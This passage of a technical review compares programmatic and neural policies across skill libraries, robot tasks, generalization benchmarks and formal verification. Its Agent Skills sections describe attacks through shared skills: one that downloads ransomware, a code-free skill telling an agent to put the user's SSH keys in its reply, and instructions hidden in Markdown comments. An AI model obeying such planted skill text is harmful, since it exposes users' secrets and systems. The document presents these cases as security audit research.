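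LEGO-Prover's gain in accuracy over Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system without a library, also disappeared when both had the same computing budget. Each LEGO-Prover attempt used about 6 times as much computation as a Draft-Sketch-Prove attempt, and 14 times as much with the model o3-mini. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
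|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all test problems | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% of them | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini, 10% of them | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

Despite these results, language models may still be able to build a useful library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the problems given to TroVE were too varied, and that Python's existing libraries already covered what those problems had in common. But a reviewer who had read LEGO-Prover's 20,000 lemmas would have saved almost no work later.

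### Reuse on robot tasks

In *SEAR*, a different group (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found far more reuse in robot control. In their main experiments, a coding agent has one hour to develop a program for a simulated task, or two hours for tasks in the hardest family. The program then runs without the language model. After each task, the system saves code skills and written notes from the best program, and the agent starts the next task with them.

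Each model also did the tasks with an empty library and the same time limit, to separate the effect of the library from that of practice within a task. A separate judge tested every finished program from ten starting states the agent had never seen. Most conditions ran three times. The table gives the percentage success rate without a library, then the change in percentage points with one.

| Model | robosuite (7 tasks) | LIBERO (40) | LIBERO-PRO (160) | LIBERO-RIG (18) | RoboLab (105) |
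|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.8 (+3.3) | 95.2 (−0.8) | 93.0 (−1.2) | 96.7 (+0.3) | 61.9 (+6.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.0 (−4.2) | 87.1 (+1.2) | 83.1 (+5.3) | 88.0 (+3.5) | 46.9 (−4.5) |
| Kimi K3 | 76.2 (+11.9) | 77.8 (0.0) | 78.3 (+2.2) | 72.0 (+22.4) | 30.1 (+21.8) |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 70.5 (+7.1) | 71.4 (+11.0) | 63.5 (+12.7) | 36.7 (+46.6) | 18.3 (+2.0) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.0 (+7.0) | 59.3 (+6.6) | 57.5 (+18.0) | 77.8 (+10.8) | 26.6 (+4.1) |

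LIBERO-RIG adds a hidden hardware fault to each task, and RoboLab has cluttered scenes in a different simulator. DeepSeek's RoboLab figures cover only the first 58 tasks, and its LIBERO-RIG figures come from a successor model, V4.1 Flash. The largest gain, Gemini's 46.6 points, is based on two runs with the library, and their results differed widely.

The library helped most when a model succeeded some of the time without it. The average gain was 12.0 points where the success rate without a library was between 30% and 80%, compared with 0.9 points where that rate was higher and 3.0 points where it was lower. Strong models had little room to improve, and weak ones rarely called the skills they had saved.

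GPT-5.6 Sol's score on RoboLab also depended on what was in the library. It scored 46.9% without a library, 42.4% with its own, 55.7% with Kimi K3's and 60.6% with Opus's. Its own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating particular objects, and the model kept reusing thresholds and offsets that didn't suit the new scene. Since the model and the time limit were the same each time, these results are strong evidence that stored code and notes can improve later programs.

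Wang and colleagues also counted how often programs reused skills. In the first half of RoboLab, the programs from Opus's three runs imported 202 distinct skills a total of 660 times. The other models reused between 26 and 126 skills. Opus wrote one skill to pinch a bowl by its rim because the bowl was wider than the gripper. Another 66 programs later imported it, so a reviewer who had read it once would not have needed to reread the same code in each of them.

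Most of the stored code still went unused. Opus's library held 306 to 322 skills by the end of a RoboLab run, and a typical final program imported five of them. Together, the final programs from a run imported only 16% to 21% of the stored modules. Newer versions had replaced 96 to 133 skills, and the most used tenth of skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses. A reviewer could read all nine helper functions in CaP-Agent0's library, but with several hundred skills it makes sense to start with those that programs call most.

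Reuse was much weaker on a physical robot. The final programs there didn't read the library, and usually only 1% to 25% of a program's lines also appeared in the same agent's program for the previous task. The main exception was the step from stacking cubes to spelling a word with lettered cubes, where the share was 40% or more for two of the three agents.

The contrast with mathematics probably comes at least partly from the tasks. A robot has to grip something in almost every task, and no standard library covers its particular gripper. The models in *SEAR* are also much stronger than those in the mathematics studies, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

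### When a reviewed function stops being right

Reuse spreads mistakes as easily as good code. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent chose its own practice tasks and had to write its own test of success. In one Opus run, the agent based its test on 16 trials. Only three were failures, and nothing had moved in any of them, so the agent had no example of a grasp that moved something and still failed. The test marked 699 later trials as successes, but 91% of them were failures. The agent had recorded the test's result in its notes as fact, so every later session inherited it. That run scored 4.6% overall, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

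A function can also become wrong after a reviewer has read it, even if its code hasn't changed. The programs that Opus developed on LIBERO locate objects by converting pixels into positions, which assumes the camera is in a particular place. They succeeded in 90% of trials under faults that did not affect the main camera, but in only 9% when the camera's position, angle or lens changed. A reviewer would have to know about the assumption and check it again for each robot.

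Constants can also remain in reused code after the reason for them is gone. One program for turning cups upright required 0.20 metres of clearance from the robot's other arm, a figure carried over from a block-pushing task. The robot's safety rules required only 0.12 metres. Nobody had tested the larger figure on cups, and it caused the program to reject a scene it could otherwise have attempted.

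Imports also make programs look shorter than they are. A typical Opus program with a library had 293 lines, but it imported another 524. The notes Opus inherited from earlier tasks also influenced its code in ways that a list of function calls wouldn't show. Between 83% and 93% of its programs contained names that came from these notes and were absent from the matching programs written without a library.

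### Agent Skills

Many libraries now in use package notes and code together. In 2025, Anthropic published an open specification for this format, called Agent Skills. A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also contain scripts and reference files. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the format with a code-review skill. Its instructions are to read all the source files in a folder, run a bundled Python script on each one and write a report.

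The agent loads a skill in stages so that a large collection doesn't fill up its prompt. At first it sees only each skill's name and description. If a skill fits the task, the agent reads the full instructions, and it runs the skill's scripts only when it needs them. Coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google support instruction files with bundled scripts.

People can share skills on public marketplaces, so users often install skills written by strangers. In December 2025, security researchers showed that a skill advertised as a tool for making animated images could download and run ransomware. Many users read only the description, which gave no sign of this.

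### Auditing public skills

Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced skills in its coding agent. They removed duplicates, very short files, skills not in English and skills whose source had disappeared, which left 31,132. Their audit had three stages:

1. A pattern matcher searched the instructions and scripts for warning signs, such as code that reads passwords or runs a program straight from the internet.
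2. A set of ready-made scanners looked for things that fixed patterns tend to miss, such as hidden text or attempts to manipulate the agent.
3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, read every skill that either of the first two stages had picked out (12,847 of them) and gave a verdict.

The audit flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1%, for faults that included careless code and risky habits as well as malice. Only 5.2% of the skills had patterns that strongly suggested bad intent. The odds of being flagged were 2.12 times as high for skills with scripts as for those without.

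Two security researchers checked the method by labelling 200 skills by hand. They agreed with 86.7% of its flags, and it caught 82.5% of the skills they considered faulty. Some of the false alarms were legitimate security tools, which have to perform dangerous operations. The language model's classifications also varied between runs, so Liu and colleagues estimate that between 23% and 30% of skills are faulty. The sample may understate how common malicious skills are, because marketplaces and the skills' authors had probably already removed some of the worst ones.

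Other counts differ widely. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the marketplaces' own scanners marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. It also cites an outside analysis of 3,984 skills that found critical flaws in 13.4%. This wide range suggests that the results depend heavily on what each scanner counts, though the marketplaces may well attract different skills. According to *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), a general malware scanner tended to flag dangerous commands and unsafe downloads, while a scanner designed for skills more often flagged overly broad instructions. Neither kind of check shows whether a skill works in a new setting.

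### Why prose is harder to verify than code

Liu and colleagues found that 88.5% of the skills they audited contained only instructions. Instructions are often easier to read than code. Almost anyone can understand "read all the source files and write a report", including people who couldn't understand a script that does the same thing.

But a proof requires an exact definition of what each statement does. Python's rules determine which files a line of code will open, while the effect of an English instruction depends on how the language model interprets it, which may change if the model or the rest of the prompt changes. The model might treat a configuration file as source code on one run and skip it on the next, or write the report without running the script. A tester can run the skill a hundred times, but this only measures how often one model complies in one set of situations.

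Tools that search for dangerous code can also miss dangerous prose. Liu and colleagues give the example of a skill that contains no code but tells the agent to summarise the user's SSH keys, which are secret files for logging in to other computers, and include them in its reply. In their audit, the pattern matcher and the other scanners agreed on only 128 of the 12,847 skills that they passed to the last stage.

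Even a careful human reader can miss an instruction in SKILL.md, because its format, Markdown, allows comments that disappear when a program displays the file as a formatted page. The agent still reads these comments, so a reviewer should read the raw text.

### What to record for each skill

A reviewer who wants to rely on an earlier review needs to know what it covered. With four kinds of information, the reviewer could catch most of the problems above.

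| Record | What to write down | A problem it would help catch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The situations tried, including failures, and who or what judged the result | A success test based on only three similar failures |
| Callers | Every program and skill that uses this one | An error in a gripping skill that 66 programs import |
| Version | The exact text reviewed, and any version that replaced it | An approval that people wrongly apply to a newer version |
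| Calls | The functions, neural networks, files and internet addresses it uses, directly or through other skills | An image tool that downloads another program |

The tests for a skill should come from a source other than the agent that wrote it. Wang and colleagues recommend ending practice on the basis of an agent's own check only if an independent check confirms it. They also suggest recording the source of each note and retesting any rule the agent wrote after a single incident. Such a record would have shown that the cup-turning program's clearance figure came from another task and had not been tested.

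The lists of each skill's callers and calls need updating as the library grows. If a skill changes, the list of callers shows which programs to test again. The list of calls has to include indirect calls, made through other skills, because two skills can be harmless separately but dangerous together, for example if one reads private files and the other posts text to a website. *SkillProbe* (2026) notes that two of the largest audits, including Liu and colleagues', did not cover such combinations.

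*Inside the Skill Market* proposes further properties to check: whether the agent reliably invokes the skill when it should, whether a result can be attributed to the skill, and whether a person can trace a run and find the step that failed. The first matters most for prose skills, since an agent can ignore them. Their test records should also name the language model and its version. If the model changes, the reviewer should treat the old results as out of date, even if the skill's text has not changed.

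## Comparing the program's performance with a neural policy's

Reviewing a policy's code takes work, so a builder will want to know how much performance they would lose by using a program instead of a neural policy. Early papers reported that programs did somewhat worse than neural policies on familiar tasks but much better in situations unlike those in training (out-of-distribution generalization). Later work suggests that much of this advantage came from how researchers trained the neural networks.

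### What a fair comparison holds equal

A comparison shows the effect of writing a policy as code only if the program and the network are otherwise alike. Both should receive the same observations. A Karel program receives information only about the robot's cell and its neighbours, while a network given the whole grid has many more inputs, some of which may correlate with the right action only in training. Both should also train on the same reward, since a driving policy rewarded more for speed will take more risks.

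Results vary with the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run, so each method needs enough runs to show how often it fails. Equal tuning effort is the hardest condition to meet. Verma and colleagues' racing sketch includes an expert's knowledge that PID controllers suit cars, and it's hard to say how much tuning of a network's settings would be equivalent.

### The racing results of 2018

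Verma and colleagues compared their racing programs with the neural policies that had guided the search for them. The programs' laps took 13% longer than the networks' on CG-Speedway-1, the easier training track, and 45% longer on Aalborg. They also tested both on four tracks that neither had trained on. The programs finished all four, while the networks crashed on each after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres.

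The programs also steered more smoothly. On CG-Speedway-1, the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network. In another test, the sensors for engine speed and track position gave no reading half the time. The program relies heavily on these two sensors, but it drove 1,976 metres on the same track before crashing, while the network drove only 21. A network trained with missing readings might have done better.

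In the follow-up paper on PROPEL, Verma and colleagues tested each policy on all the tracks it had not trained on. The neural policies again crashed significantly more often than the programs, but the researchers wrote that their own method's generalization left much room for improvement.

### A more cautious network

The programs may have coped with new tracks simply because they drove more slowly. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, tested this by changing the network's reward. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint of their paper, *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*. The reward at each moment is

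β · V cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

Here V is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the car's distance from the centre line. The original experiments used β = 1, and the cautious version uses β = 0.5. Every term contains V, so the reward equals V × (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|), and going faster raises the reward only when the expression in brackets is positive. If the car points straight along the track at a distance of 0.6 from the centre, that expression is 0.4 with β = 1, so going faster raises the reward. With β = 0.5 it is −0.1, so going faster lowers the reward.

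In the table, the first two columns of lap times are from 2018, and the last column shows the number of cautious networks that could complete the track. Each group of unseen tracks follows its training track.

| Track | Network, original reward | Program | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54.27 | 1:01.56 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
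| CG Track 2 | crashed | 1:40.57 | 1:48 | 10 of 13 (76%) |
| E-Road | crashed | 1:51.59 | 1:54 | 9 of 13 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 1:49.66 | 2:38.87 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine-2 | crashed | 3:16.68 | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen | crashed | 3:19.77 | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Most of the networks that learned their training track could now drive on the unseen tracks too. Those trained on Aalborg were faster than the program on all three tracks in their group, so they did not generalize just by driving more slowly.

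Fewer than half of the 30 runs on CG-Speedway-1 learned that track. A builder can spot the failed runs during training and discard them, but still has to spend compute on them. A third of the 30 runs produced a policy that could finish CG Track 2. The program's perfect record comes from only three runs, however, and most programs from the same search crashed in the PROPEL paper's larger test on Alpine-2.

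The comparison still isn't equal, because the program's results come from the original reward. It shows that networks can generalize to these tracks, but not which kind of policy would do better under the same reward. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that faster programs, if the search found them, would also fail on new tracks. Comparing programs and networks at equal lap times would help settle this.

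Neural racing policies have also improved since 2018. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (Grooten et al., 2026) reports that a single policy trained in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing simulator, could reliably drive vehicles it hadn't been trained on. Driving a new vehicle differs from driving a new track, but this result makes it less likely that the 2018 crashes reflected a general weakness of neural networks.

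### Larger grids in Karel

Trivedi and colleagues' neural policy for Karel mazes, which failed on the large grids, was an LSTM, a network with a learned memory. They gave the policy a memory because the nearby cells don't always determine the right action. On a staircase, for example, the robot can have the same surroundings going up as coming down.

Rajabpour and colleagues replaced the LSTM with a simpler network without memory and gave it the robot's last action as an extra input, which is often enough to tell the two situations apart. They trained it with PPO on the same small grids and tested it on 100-by-100-cell grids. The table gives the average return on the large grids, with the return on the small grids in brackets.

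| Policy | StairClimber | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program (LEAPS) | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.21 (0.81) | 0.45 (0.45) | 0.00 (0.45) |
| Network with the whole grid | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.00 (1.00) | 0.01 (0.32) | 0.00 (0.29) | 0.00 (0.90) |
| LSTM with nearby cells | 0.00 (0.13) | 0.04 (1.00) | 0.15 (0.63) | 0.37 (0.36) | 0.02 (0.32) |
| Simple network with nearby cells and last action | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (1.00) | 0.04 (0.59) |

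The simple network matched the programs on two tasks and beat them on two, while every policy failed on the large Harvester grid. A rule such as "follow the right-hand wall" uses only nearby cells, so it works the same way in a maze of any size. A network that receives the whole grid has to learn such a rule from far more inputs, and a 100-by-100 grid is unlike anything it was trained on. But using only nearby cells can also hurt performance. On the small Harvester grid, where the robot has to clear markers from all over the grid, the network that receives the whole grid did best.

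The programs in this table might not be the best possible in Karel, since Carvalho and colleagues' hill climbing found better ones than LEAPS did on the harder tasks. The new network also had 30 seeds, while the other policies had five. Even so, the earlier networks' failures on large grids no longer count as evidence that programs generalize better in Karel.

### Parking in a tighter space

The Parking task comes from Inala and colleagues' work on state machines. A car must leave a space between two parked cars by going back and forth. A suitable state machine drives forward and to the left until the car in front is too close, then backward and to the right, repeats this until the way out is clear, and then straightens the car. The gap between the parked cars is 12.0 to 13.5 units in training and only 11.0 to 12.0 in the test.

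Rajabpour and colleagues compared 30 runs of the state-machine method with 15 runs of DQN, a standard method for training neural policies with a fixed set of actions. They tested each resulting policy from 100 starting positions for each range of gaps.

| Measure | State machines | Neural policies |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, training gaps | 26% | 86% |
| Average success, tighter gaps | 16% | 18% |
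| Policies with no failures, training gaps | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Policies with no failures, tighter gaps | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

On average, the state machines and the networks did about equally badly in the tighter gaps. But two state machines and six networks had no failures in training, and of these, both state machines also had no failures in the tighter gaps, while every network failed at least once. State machines would therefore be the better choice for a builder who trained many policies and kept only those with no failures in training, though two successes are weak evidence that this would happen again.

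Each switch in the state machine depends on a simple condition, such as whether the distance to the car in front is 0.30 or less. A network normally uses all its inputs for such a decision, so it can pick up accidental patterns in the training gaps. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that even a decision tree could solve the task if its inputs included the car's last action, so the difficulty isn't that networks can't represent a solution. They tried several training methods and found no network that reliably generalized.

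### Two conditions for generalization

The final version of the paper, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, explains these results with two conditions. The class of possible policies must contain one that generalizes (expressivity), and the search must be able to find it (discoverability).

In the racing experiments, both the sketch and the network could represent a careful driver. Training the network with the original reward produced a faster, more fragile driver, while training it with the cautious reward produced a careful one. In Karel, having fewer inputs made the general rule easier to find. In Parking, networks can represent a solution in principle, but training didn't find one.

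The second condition can be hard to meet because a search can select policies only by their performance in training. If a reckless driving policy earns the most reward on the training track, a better search will find it more often. Restricting the language can exclude some policies that succeed in training for the wrong reasons, and so can restricting a network's inputs.

The conditions help diagnose a failure but don't predict which kind of policy will perform better on a new task. A builder whose network fails in new situations should check its inputs and reward before concluding that the task needs a program.

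### A maze that requires memory

Rajabpour and colleagues also looked for a task on which programs should have a real advantage. In Karel's usual maze, the robot always has a wall beside it, so it can follow the wall without remembering where it has been. Their sparse maze has wide corridors, where this strategy can fail. To find the shortest path to the goal, an agent has to keep track of the cells it has visited.

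For the program, they used FunSearch with the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 Coder as the generator. After 21 rounds, it wrote breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that works as follows:

1. Put the starting cell in a queue.
2. Take the cell at the front of the queue. If it is the goal, stop.
3. Add each of its open neighbours to the back of the queue, unless the neighbour has been there before.
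4. Go back to step 2.

The algorithm examines every cell one step from the start, then every cell two steps away, and so on, so it reaches the goal by a shortest path. It does not depend on the size of the maze. The program earned the full return of 1.00 on mazes of 20 by 20 cells, the size used in the search for a program, and on mazes of 100 by 100. The neural policy was a GRU, a network with a learned memory similar to an LSTM's, trained with PPO on the small mazes. Over 30 seeds, its average return was 0.09 on the small mazes and 0.11 on the large ones.

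But the program could jump between cells. If the first cell in the queue is ten steps west of the start and the next is ten steps east, breadth-first search examines one right after the other, while a robot would need up to 20 moves to get between them. The program found a path on a map that it could examine anywhere, which is easier than walking through an unknown maze. A depth-first search, which goes down one path and backs up at a dead end, would be closer to what a robot can do. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* mentions a version of depth-first search that finds shortest paths, but the generator didn't write that version.

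The generator had almost certainly trained on many copies of breadth-first search, a standard topic in introductory algorithms courses, while the GRU had no prior training. The result also comes from a single run of FunSearch. It is good evidence that a language model can supply a textbook algorithm when a task needs one, but weaker evidence that code is a better form for policies in general.

Other work does suggest that networks have trouble with long paths. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong et al., 2026) found that language models could find shortest paths on maps they hadn't trained on, but consistently failed when the problems were longer than those in training. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but didn't extend this limit, and extra computation at inference time didn't remove it. Breadth-first search can find shortest paths of any length, given enough time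 and memory.

### Survival in an artificial world

*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) compares programs and networks over far more trials, using artificial life simulations, in which creatures live, reproduce and die. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt a grid world from 1991 that contains plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Agents inherit their policies with random changes and also learn during their lives. Each agent inherits an evaluation function that scores its current situation, and actions that raise the score become more likely. A trial ends when every agent is dead or after 2,000 steps.

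Each program is a list of two rules, and each rule has a condition and a set of preferences among the four directions. The conditions are soft, as in Qiu and Zhu's blended "if", so each takes a value g between 0 and 1. The first rule has weight g₁ and the second has weight (1 − g₁) × g₂. If g₁ is 0.7 and g₂ is 0.5, the weights are 0.70 and 0.15.

Programs and networks received the same 28 inputs and started from the same conditions in each of 4,000 trials. The table gives the average number of steps before all the agents died, counting each trial that reached the limit as 2,000 steps.

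| How the policy could change | Programs | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,277 | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,149 | 1,015 |
| Evolution only | 1,013 | 837 |

Agents that moved at random lasted 864 steps, longer than the networks that could only evolve. When agents could both evolve and learn, those with programs lasted 202 steps longer than those with networks (95% confidence interval: 180 to 223). The true difference may be larger, because 902 trials with programs reached the step limit, compared with 479 with networks.

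With 4,000 trials per method, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but the tuning might. Both methods used the same learning and mutation rates, which could suit one better than the other. The networks had a single layer, to match the 1991 design, so the result is little evidence about larger ones. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo also turned the evaluation function into a list of rules, which could have improved learning even with a neural policy. This can't be the whole explanation, since the programs also did better with evolution alone, where the evaluation function has no effect.

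These programs are also a borderline case of an inspectable policy, because each condition is a weighted sum of all 28 inputs. Together, the two conditions contain as many weights as the whole network that chose the neural agents' actions. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo call the rules more interpretable in principle and leave interpreting them to future research.

### Scheduling jobs on machines

In job-shop scheduling, a factory has a set of jobs, each of which must visit several machines in a fixed order, and wants to finish the last job as early as possible. Many factories use simple dispatching rules, such as "do the shortest operation next". The method in *Scheduling That Speaks*, called ProRL, searches for a program that picks one of five such rules at each step. One of its programs is:

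```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    use "most work remaining"
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    use "least operations remaining"
else:
    use "shortest processing time"
```

The five inputs describe the state of the factory. AM, for instance, is the share of machines that are free, and LD measures how evenly the work is spread across the machines.

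The main neural baseline was a policy trained with PPO, which chose among the same dispatching rules as the program. Both methods had 10,000 practice schedules for each problem and received a reward only when a schedule was complete. The table covers four problem sizes from a standard benchmark and gives each method's gap, the percentage by which its finishing time exceeded the best known time. If the best known schedule takes 1,000 minutes, a gap of 10% means the method's schedule takes 1,100 minutes.

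| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | PPO choosing rules | Program choosing rules | Network building whole schedules | Constraint solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.71 | 16.96 | 9.14 | 6.50 | 0.02 |
| 30 × 20 | 23.44 | 20.83 | 14.87 | 12.70 | 2.80 |
| 50 × 20 | 16.57 | 16.67 | 7.08 | 7.60 | 2.80 |
| 100 × 20 | 7.74 | 7.06 | 1.02 | 2.10 | 3.90 |

The program beat PPO at all 16 combinations of size and benchmark in the main results, even with only 100 practice schedules against PPO's 10,000. This is likely because the reward arrives only at the end of a schedule. PPO has to use that reward to estimate how good each intermediate state is, while ProRL's search compares the finishing times of complete schedules. PPO's difficulty comes from how it trains, so a network trained by a similar search might also do well.

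The program does worse against networks that build whole schedules. The one in the table beat the program in 12 of the 16 cases, and the program won only in cases with at least 50 jobs. The constraint solver, which had up to an hour per problem, beat the program in 15 of the 16 cases. ProRL needed about 22 minutes on average.

These results don't show whether ProRL's programs generalize, because it trained a new program for each problem and scored it on that same problem. Some of the networks are trained in advance and then schedule problems they haven't seen, which is harder. A factory that wants only a good schedule for a known set of jobs would usually do better with the solver.

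### Where programs match, beat or trail networks

Programs and networks perform about equally well when a short rule based on a few readings is enough and both receive those readings, as in Karel's mazes and the racing tracks. A suitably trained network may generalize just as well on such tasks, so the reason to choose a program is that people can read it or prove things about it.

Programs tend to outperform neural policies when the programming language already contains useful components and the reward gives little information about individual decisions. In scheduling, even the worst choice the program can make is a dispatching rule that factories already use. Programs can also do better when the solution is an algorithm the generator has learned from other people's code. The sparse maze is one example, and the puzzle PegJump, where the code policy has a large lead over GPT-5.2-High, may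 be another.

Networks tend to outperform programs when performance depends on many small adjustments that the program's language cannot express. In 2018, networks drove the fastest laps on both training tracks. Networks that build schedules one operation at a time can also make choices that a program limited to five dispatching rules cannot. Results on robots are mixed, since CaP-Agent0's code did better than the vision-language-action model π0.5 with new instructions but worse overall with new positions.

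## Proving properties of the program

Even if a neural policy performs just as well, a builder may prefer a program that can be verified. Verification is a mathematical proof that a policy has a stated property for every input in a given range.

### What a verifier needs

A verifier is a tool that searches for a proof that a program has a given property. It needs the program and a specification, which states the property exactly. If the property concerns the outcome of the program's actions, the verifier also needs a model of the environment, which gives the next state for every state and action.

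Verifiers often work by searching for a counterexample. To check that a program's output never exceeds 53, for example, the verifier uses a constraint solver to look for an input that makes the output greater than 53. If the solver finds one, the property is false and the input shows how it fails. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the property holds. Continuous sensor readings allow infinitely many inputs, so the solver works with inequalities, which let it rule out whole ranges of inputs at once. If it runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

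*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Lunar Lander. The solver looks for a state in which the spacecraft is close to the ground and the policy pushes it downwards. If such a state exists, the craft might crash. The query covers only the program, so it doesn't show whether the craft would ever reach that state. To prove that the craft never crashes, the verifier would need a model of its flight.

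### Limits on the accelerator

Verma and colleagues proved two kinds of property for the racing program, both about the program alone. Assuming that engine-speed readings lie between 0 and 1 and position readings between −1 and 1, they proved that the accelerator command always lies between −54.53 and 53.03.

Anyone can check this result by hand by adding the extremes of the program's three terms. The highest output uses the 0.44 target for a centred car, and the lowest uses the other target, 0.40.

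| Term | Highest value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 3.97 × (0.44 − 0) = 1.747 | 3.97 × (0.40 − 1) = −2.382 |
| Integral, five readings | 0.01 × 5 × 0.44 = 0.022 | 0.01 × 5 × (−0.60) = −0.030 |
| Derivative | 48.79 × (1 − 0) = 48.790 | 48.79 × (0 − 1) = −48.790 |
| Sum | 50.559 | −51.202 |

Both sums are inside the proved bounds. They slightly overestimate the true range because the terms can't all reach their extremes together. The highest derivative term requires the second-to-last reading to be 1, while the highest integral term requires all five readings to be 0. Accounting for this conflict lowers the maximum by 0.01. The proof holds even with the overestimate, because the wider range still contains every output the program can produce.

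The same sum for the steering program gives a maximum of 101.18, or 101.08 after allowing for the shared readings. The second figure is the bound Verma and colleagues proved.

The paper acknowledges that these bounds are not very useful in the racing simulator, which clips the commands to a fixed range. The extreme values also require the engine speed to jump across its whole range between two readings. A real engine is unlikely to do this, but a verifier without a model of the engine has to allow for it.

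They also proved that the accelerator command changes smoothly when the engine speed is nearly steady. If the changes in engine speed over six steps add up to less than 0.006, two consecutive commands differ by less than 0.49. This limit can be checked by hand. Changes in engine speed affect the command most if they all happen in the latest step, where they contribute (3.97 + 0.01 + 48.79) × 0.006 = 0.317. The car may also enter or leave the narrow band around the centre line at that moment, which switches the target and adds 0.161, for a total of about 0.48. The "if" therefore accounts for about a third of the largest possible jump, though a reader could easily take it for a minor detail. The proof doesn't show that the car stays on the track, because that depends on the car and the track as well as the program.

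### VIPER

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) chose decision trees because they wanted to prove properties of policies acting in their environments. A tree is easy to translate into inequalities because each path from the top of the tree to an action is a list of comparisons, such as "the ball is left of 12 and moving right".

Their method, VIPER, distils the tree from a neural policy. Like the racing search, it builds on DAgger, but plain DAgger treats every disagreement with the oracle as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues describe a chain of states where counting disagreements would favour the worse of two policies. That policy agrees with the oracle everywhere except at the single turn that leads to the reward, so it earns nothing. The better policy disagrees with the oracle almost everywhere but reaches a slightly smaller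 reward at the other end of the chain.

VIPER therefore gives each state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total future reward if the oracle acts from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the total if the agent takes action a first and the oracle acts after that. The weight is the cost of the worst possible action in that state. If the oracle would earn 100 from a state and the worst action would reduce this to 20, the weight is 80. If the worst action would reduce it only to 99, the weight is 1. Training proceeds as follows:

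1. The oracle plays, and VIPER stores the states it reaches together with its actions.
2. VIPER draws a training set from the stored states, so that a state with weight 80 is 80 times as likely to appear as a state with weight 1.
3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to this training set.
4. The tree plays, VIPER adds the states it reaches with the oracle's actions for them, and the process returns to step 2.

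After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best.

The weighting makes the trees much smaller. In the Atari game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the objects as inputs, VIPER's smallest tree with a perfect score had 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for DAgger. For a score of 20 out of 21, VIPER's tree had 127 nodes and DAgger's had 3,459.

### A failure that testing missed

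Bastani and colleagues had no model of how Atari Pong works internally, so they built a toy version to prove that a policy never loses. A ball bounces around a frictionless box, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom to stop the ball from leaving. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that earned the maximum reward in its test games.

"Never loses" covers an unlimited stretch of time, which a solver can't check step by step. Bastani and colleagues instead specified that whenever the ball starts in the top half of the box, it returns there within a fixed number of steps. If this always holds, the ball keeps returning and the game never ends. They set the limit at 40 steps, the longest a trip down and back up can take in a box 20 units high, assuming the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step. They gave the solver the rules of the game and the tree as linear inequalities, one set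 for each step.

The solver found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle swung back and forth and missed it. Bastani and colleagues examined this case and found two fixes. They could add a condition at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there, or make the paddle one unit longer. After either change, the solver proved in under five seconds that the policy never loses.

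The first repair shows a practical advantage of a readable policy, because a person could find the faulty decision and change it without retraining. Lengthening the paddle changes the environment instead, which on a physical machine could mean redesigning the hardware. The original neural policy didn't fail in this case, but Bastani and colleagues point out that they couldn't tell whether it failed in others.

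### What the proofs simplify

They also verified policies for cart-pole, a task in which a cart moves sideways to balance a pole. The table shows what each of their proofs covers.

| Policy | Proved property | Model of the environment | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong, 31 nodes after repair | The ball never gets past the paddle | The exact rules of the toy game | Under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, moving right | The pole doesn't fall in the first ten steps | A linear approximation | 1.5 seconds |
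| Cart-pole, standing still | The pole returns to upright from a small region around it | A fifth-degree polynomial approximation | 3.9 seconds |
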